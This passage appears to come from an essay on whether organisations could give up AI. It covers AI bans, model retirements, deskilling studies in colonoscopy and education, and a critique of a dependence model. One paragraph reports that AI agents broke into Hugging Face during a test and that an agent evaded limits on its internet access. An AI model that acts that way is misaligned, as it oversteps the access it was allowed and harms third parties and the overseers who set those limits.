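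A longer test came in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Many people found ways around the block, so the recovery does not show that programmers could work as well without ChatGPT.

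Kreitmeir and Raschky later got a different result in a study of more than 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly did more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones did less well on routine tasks. Few people had come to rely on ChatGPT by then, because it was only about four months old when the ban began. A ban now could have a much larger effect.

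When companies retire a model, they usually have another one ready. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. The objections show how attached people can become to a particular model, but these users still had access to AI throughout.

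Some firms have returned work from AI to people. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting customer service staff again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts in August 2025, weeks after linking them to a new AI phone system, and said it had misjudged how many staff it needed.

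These firms changed course because AI had done the job less well than they hoped, much as people in the lower Ica valley went back to wild food after their fields failed. They also acted within about two years, while plenty of experienced people were still available to hire. Neither case shows whether a firm could give up AI that had worked well for a decade. Firms that rehire a few people rarely make the news, so nobody knows how common such reversals are.

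In 2026, two AI developers halted some of their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

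OpenAI went further in September, after an agent evaded limits on its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), it paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and their use with software tools. The pause on tool use came closest to a withdrawal. But all these pauses were meant to control dangerous systems, and none tested whether hospitals, banks or software companies could manage without AI. They do show that a developer can survive stopping part of its work for weeks.

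Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its pause that summer is compatible with this decision, because the pause was short and covered only part of its training. A company can stop some work for a few weeks, but it could fall behind its rivals during a long halt. This is evidence that competition makes it hard for one developer to stop alone, but not much evidence about the companies that buy its models.

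### How reliance on AI differs from reliance on crops

AI has not yet produced extra people to feed, so giving it up would be much easier than giving up farming. People in a crowded valley would have starved without their crops, while a software company that loses a third of its output releases fewer features. Giving up AI would become harder if it came to run the farms, hospitals and supply chains that keep people alive, or if a government relied on AI's output to pay pensions. The best measurements so far come from software and do not measure how close other parts of the economy are to that level of dependence.

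Reliance on AI is also growing far faster than reliance on crops did. People in Belize used maize for at least 1,600 years before it became their staple, whereas the software company doubled its output per developer in the ten months after it set its target. Because the change has been so fast, most working adults learned their jobs before they had AI and can still teach others, which helps anyone who wants to withdraw. But a company may also have little warning. Just as fast population growth left the valley's people less time to turn back, a company whose software grows quickly could pass its own limit between one annual budget and the next.

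Unlike the first farmers, who could not have known what would happen to their descendants, people now can foresee some of the consequences of relying on AI. They can keep staff, records and older systems, which should make withdrawal easier, provided someone will pay for a fallback that may never be used. Kulveit and colleagues argue that foresight can also speed up reliance if students avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over.

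A few companies supply most of the leading AI models, whereas no small group controlled farming. Governments that wanted to halt these models would have to deal with far fewer parties than there were villages in a farming region, so an agreement should be easier to reach and to check. This concentration also means that users may lose AI without choosing to. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf.

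Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are more like saved seed. Jedlička cites Meta's Llama and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek as examples. A firm with its own copy can keep running it if a supplier cuts the firm off, but such copies also prevent governments from ending the use of AI by closing a few companies.

Early states needed farmers so badly that they punished people who fled. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, states and firms that depend on AI's output will not need people in this way, so refusing to work will have little effect on them. This would also make withdrawal harder. The software company had not stopped needing people by April 2026. Its number of active developers grew by about half while output per developer doubled.

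## Loss of human skill under AI assistance

An organisation that gives up AI needs people who can do the work without it. It may lack them because workers lost the skill after a tool took over the task (deskilling), or because nobody ever learned it, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls "never-skilling".

Deskilling, in which people lose a skill they once had, can affect a whole profession within months, but they can probably relearn the skill faster than a beginner could learn it. Never-skilling, in which newcomers never learn the skill, is slower and harder to reverse. Suppose careers last 40 years and a fortieth of a profession retires each year. If every newcomer learned to work only with AI, half the profession would still have the old skill after 20 years, and nobody would after 40.

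### Doctors who worked with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the tool was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the change, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4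 per cent. In the three months after it, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI, or 22.4 per cent. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients.

A fall this large would be unlikely by chance, but the clinics had also changed in other ways. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried as a result. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that nobody reported how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

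The detection rate with AI in those months was 25.3 per cent, also below the earlier 28.4 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance. A loss of skill could have lowered both rates, but so could different patients or shorter examinations. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 with it and 27.2 after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. Once the analysis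 allowed for which doctor did each examination, their odds of finding such a polyp were about the same after AI as before it.

These results do not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. AI had not helped them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

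A third study, summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), followed 53 doctors over three years. In examinations without AI, those who already found many adenomas kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

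If the Polish doctors did get worse, lack of practice is an unlikely reason, because they still did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused when it is off. Their focus might return soon after the AI is removed, which would explain why the Norwegian doctors showed no loss. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that deskilling may be temporary, but they did not observe a loss followed by a recovery.

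### Learners who let AI do the work

The evidence on never-skilling is stronger because researchers have run randomised experiments. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes one in which nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some classes could use GPT-4 freely, others used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. Students with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48 per cent better than the book group on the practice problems, but 17 per cent worse in an exam without AI. Students with the hint version did 127 per cent better than the book group on the practice problems and about as well in the exam.

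*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, against 67 per cent for those without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Programmers who asked the AI to explain things tended to score higher than those who had it write the code, but they all chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

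Neither experiment shows anyone losing a skill, since the participants were learning something new. They also worked for a few hours at most and were tested soon afterward. A student who learns too little in four lessons using AI may catch up in the fifth, but one who uses it the same way throughout school may never catch up. No experiment has yet lasted long enough to show how common that is.

### A model in which people cannot recover

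Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that dependence on AI can become practically irreversible. Their model follows people's skill, *H*, and the share of tasks they delegate to AI, *D*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first part is learning, which happens at a rate *α* and only through the tasks people still do themselves. People learn slowly if they know very little or have little left to learn. A small floor, *ε* = 0.01, lets even people with no skill begin to learn. The second part is forgetting, at a rate *β*, which increases with delegation.

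Delegation changes according to

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*),

if everyone delegates equally. *K* is the AI's ability on the same scale as human skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a rate *γ*, and when others delegate, at a rate *δ*.

When *K* is below 1, the model has two stable states, one in which people have full skill and delegate nothing and one in which they have no skill and delegate everything. Starting points between them lead to one or the other, as in the model of shifting cultivation, where the two states were forest and scrub.

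Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with some random variation. Final skill stayed above 0.8 when the AI's ability was below 0.8, but fell to 0.59 at an ability of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.9. They put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where skill fell most steeply in the simulation, but the equations have no tipping point there. The state with full skill loses its stability only when *K* reaches 1.

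The threshold also depends on people's initial skill and how much they already delegate. With *γ* and *δ* both at 0.5, the paper's usual values, delegation shrinks only if people's skill (*H*) is greater than the AI's ability (*K*) plus the share of tasks they delegate (*D*). The simulated people start with an average skill of 0.8 and delegate 10 per cent of their tasks, so delegation begins to grow whenever the AI's ability is above 0.7. If they started with a skill of 0.95 and delegated 2 per cent, delegation would begin to shrink at any ability below 0.93. The threshold of 0.85 therefore cannot be used to judge how capable AI must be to endanger a profession whose members start with more skill.

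### How fast skill returns

Park and colleagues argue that the loss of skill is irreversible because people relearn so slowly from nothing. They give a timescale of about 1/(*αε*), or 100/*α*, where *α* is the learning rate. At their usual rate of 0.05, they calculate that going from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 time units, even if people stopped using AI completely.

Their own equation gives a much shorter time. With *D* at zero, the forgetting term disappears, and the time to go from no skill to *H* is

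*t* = ln[(*H* + *ε*) / (*ε*(1 − *H*))] / (*α*(1 + *ε*)).

For *H* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is 102 and its logarithm is 4.62, so the time is about 4.6/*α*, or 92 units at a learning rate of 0.05. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(*αε*), the time people would take to reach full skill, rather than half, if they kept learning at their initial speed. But in the model, learning speeds up until people have about half of full skill. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which is almost exactly what the equation gives if people start from a skill of 0.01 instead of zero.

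Park and colleagues also write that a society that delegates for a decade "would require centuries" of practice without AI to recover. But at the rates in their simulations, people who delegate everything take about 154 time units to fall from full skill to 0.01, and then need 78 units without AI to regain half of full skill and 121 to regain nine-tenths. If the decline took a decade, regaining nine-tenths would take about eight years.

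Recovery could take centuries with a different learning rate. At the paper's estimate from school tests, 0.013, skill would take about 350 time units, probably years, to rise from zero to half. But the forgetting rate from the same tests is only 0.004, so a decade of complete delegation would remove about 4 per cent of people's skill. No pair of rates in the paper makes recovery nearly as slow as the paper claims.

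In this model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating. As long as the AI is available and much better than they are, they have no reason to practise. If the AI came back after a pause with an ability of 0.85, and people began by delegating 2 per cent of their tasks, they would need a skill above 0.87 to avoid sliding back into dependence. Reaching that level from zero would take about 130 time units without AI. That is a long time to enforce a ban, but people could still relearn the skill.

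The equation may even overestimate how long relearning takes, because it treats people who once had a skill like beginners. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, accept the long-established finding that people relearn faster than they first learned, but argue that in aviation or medicine the delay can itself be disastrous. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, and it hit the Atlantic less than five minutes later. More training before the flight would have helped, but the crew had no time to relearn anything during the emergency.

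### Where the model's numbers come from

The evidence for the forgetting rates is weak too. Park and colleagues estimate the rate in each of four fields from a single measured decline. A curve with one adjustable number can always be made to fit one data point. The education figure comes from the Turkish students, who had learned less than their classmates but had not forgotten anything. For aviation, Park and colleagues treat 38 per cent of pilots failing a task as a 38 per cent loss of skill.

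For colonoscopy, the estimate leaves out whatever the doctors learned from the 47 per cent of examinations they did without AI. The paper sets the learning rate at 1 for these estimates. With that rate in the full equation, the doctors' skill would settle only about 4 per cent below its maximum, but the model is supposed to reproduce a relative decline of 21 per cent.

Park and colleagues also fitted the model to the PISA mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. The fit is close, but scores differ so much between countries that a model can fit well by starting each country at its own level. They measured delegation by internet access, and ChatGPT came out only in late 2022, so these scores can hardly show effects of modern AI. The average across developed countries fell from 500 to 472, and 17 points of that drop came between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed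 schools. Curriculum changes and poverty could also have affected scores.

According to the paper, the threshold is a hypothesis and no evidence yet supports the two stable states. To test them, researchers would have to take AI away from people who had relied on it for years and measure their skill repeatedly as they relearned.

### Relearning with books but without teachers

Relearning a modern profession should often be easier than relearning to forage. Early farmers could learn foraging only from living people, but a programmer or accountant can also use textbooks, old files and recordings. In 2015, the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars after years without them, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Practice can also be safer in a modern profession, since pilots can make mistakes in a simulator that would kill them in the air, while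 an inexperienced forager could die from eating the wrong mushroom.

AI itself could also help. The tutoring version of GPT-4 avoided the harm to students, although those who used it scored no higher on the exam than classmates with books. A hospital could use such tutors to train its staff if it planned to give up AI over five years, but not if it lost access overnight.

A skill is hard to recover from written records when it depends on things people never wrote down. In the 2000s, US engineers had trouble making Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads that an American plant had produced until 1989. The plant had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The engineers eventually discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, which the first makers had not realised. Recovering the process took years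 and cost tens of millions of dollars.

Some tasks that AI does have no earlier human method to return to. Banks use software to check card payments for fraud within a fraction of a second, and they never had enough staff to check each payment by hand. A bank that gave up this software would have to accept more fraud or slower payments. Early farmers did have an earlier method, because their ancestors had fed themselves by foraging.

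The calculator is a more reassuring precedent. Few people can now work out a square root by hand, but anyone who needs to can learn from a book in an afternoon. Margondai and colleagues discuss fears that writing would erode human skill, which go back to Plato, and accept that neither writing nor calculators made human ability collapse. They think AI is different because it can take over judgement as well as single tasks such as arithmetic, and because companies profit when people use it more. The first reason is stronger, because a person who has lost one skill can use others to relearn it, but that is harder for someone who has also stopped reading closely and checking arguments.

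### Practice, drills and retained experts

People could also avoid much of this relearning by practising without AI. Park and colleagues recommend doing 20 per cent of tasks unaided, or one day in a five-day week. In their simulation with an AI ability of 0.9, this nearly doubles final skill, from 0.159 to 0.305. That is still less than two-fifths of the starting level and well below the 0.5 that they count as resilient. Passing 0.5 takes 40 per cent practice.

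The amount of practice people need depends on how fast they forget (*β*) relative to how fast they learn (*α*). If they practise a fixed share *p* of tasks and delegate the rest, skill in the equation settles at roughly 1 − (*β*/*α*)(1 − *p*)/*p*, or close to zero if that value is negative. The table uses three pairs of rates from the paper and includes the learning floor.

| Source of the rates | Forgetting rate divided by learning rate | Skill kept with 20 per cent practice | Skill kept with 40 per cent practice |
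|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy estimate | 0.02 | 92 per cent | 97 per cent |
| School tests | 0.31 | 4 per cent | 55 per cent |
| Simulations | 0.6 | 1 per cent | 15 per cent |

The simulations give higher figures than the last row, probably because the simulated AI can do only about 70 per cent of tasks. One day a week could preserve nearly all of a skill or almost none, and an employer cannot use the model to find out which, because nobody has measured the rates properly.

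The loss from a weekly day without AI is easier to estimate. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent. With a gain of that size, working without AI one day a week would reduce total output by about 6 per cent. In medicine, some of the loss might fall on patients. If AI does help a doctor find more adenomas, some patients examined on the AI-free day will leave with growths that the doctor would have found with AI.

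Field evidence for such rules is thin. The US Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, but this advice is not evidence of how much practice is enough. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 airline pilots in a simulator and found that long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less accurately by hand than short-haul pilots. This suggests that practice matters, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. In an earlier simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that pilots' handling skills had held up fairly well after long use of automation, but that pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. Practice therefore has to include the thinking that automation has taken over.

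If the Polish doctors did lose skill while working unaided almost half the time, a 20 per cent rule would not have protected them. Monitoring doctors' results might protect them better. Zhou describes a programme at her hospital that tracks each doctor's detection rate and time spent looking, and helps those who fall behind. A clinic with AI could report the detection rate without AI separately, and would then notice a decline within months.

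Drills reduce output less. An office that turns off its AI for one day a year loses less than 0.2 per cent of its annual output, on the same estimate of AI's effect. One day is too little to maintain a skill, but it shows which tasks nobody can still do without AI. Managers should sometimes hold the drill without warning, because staff who know the date can prepare for it or postpone difficult work.

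An employer could also keep a few experts who always work unaided, much as a farming village could preserve its foraging knowledge while some families still lived partly on wild food. If 5 people in an office of 100 work without AI, the office loses about 1.6 per cent of its output. If each skilled person can train four colleagues in two years, the office could have 25 skilled people after two years and all 100 after four. It would still need a way to get its work done during those years, and the experts would have to take on apprentices well before they retired.
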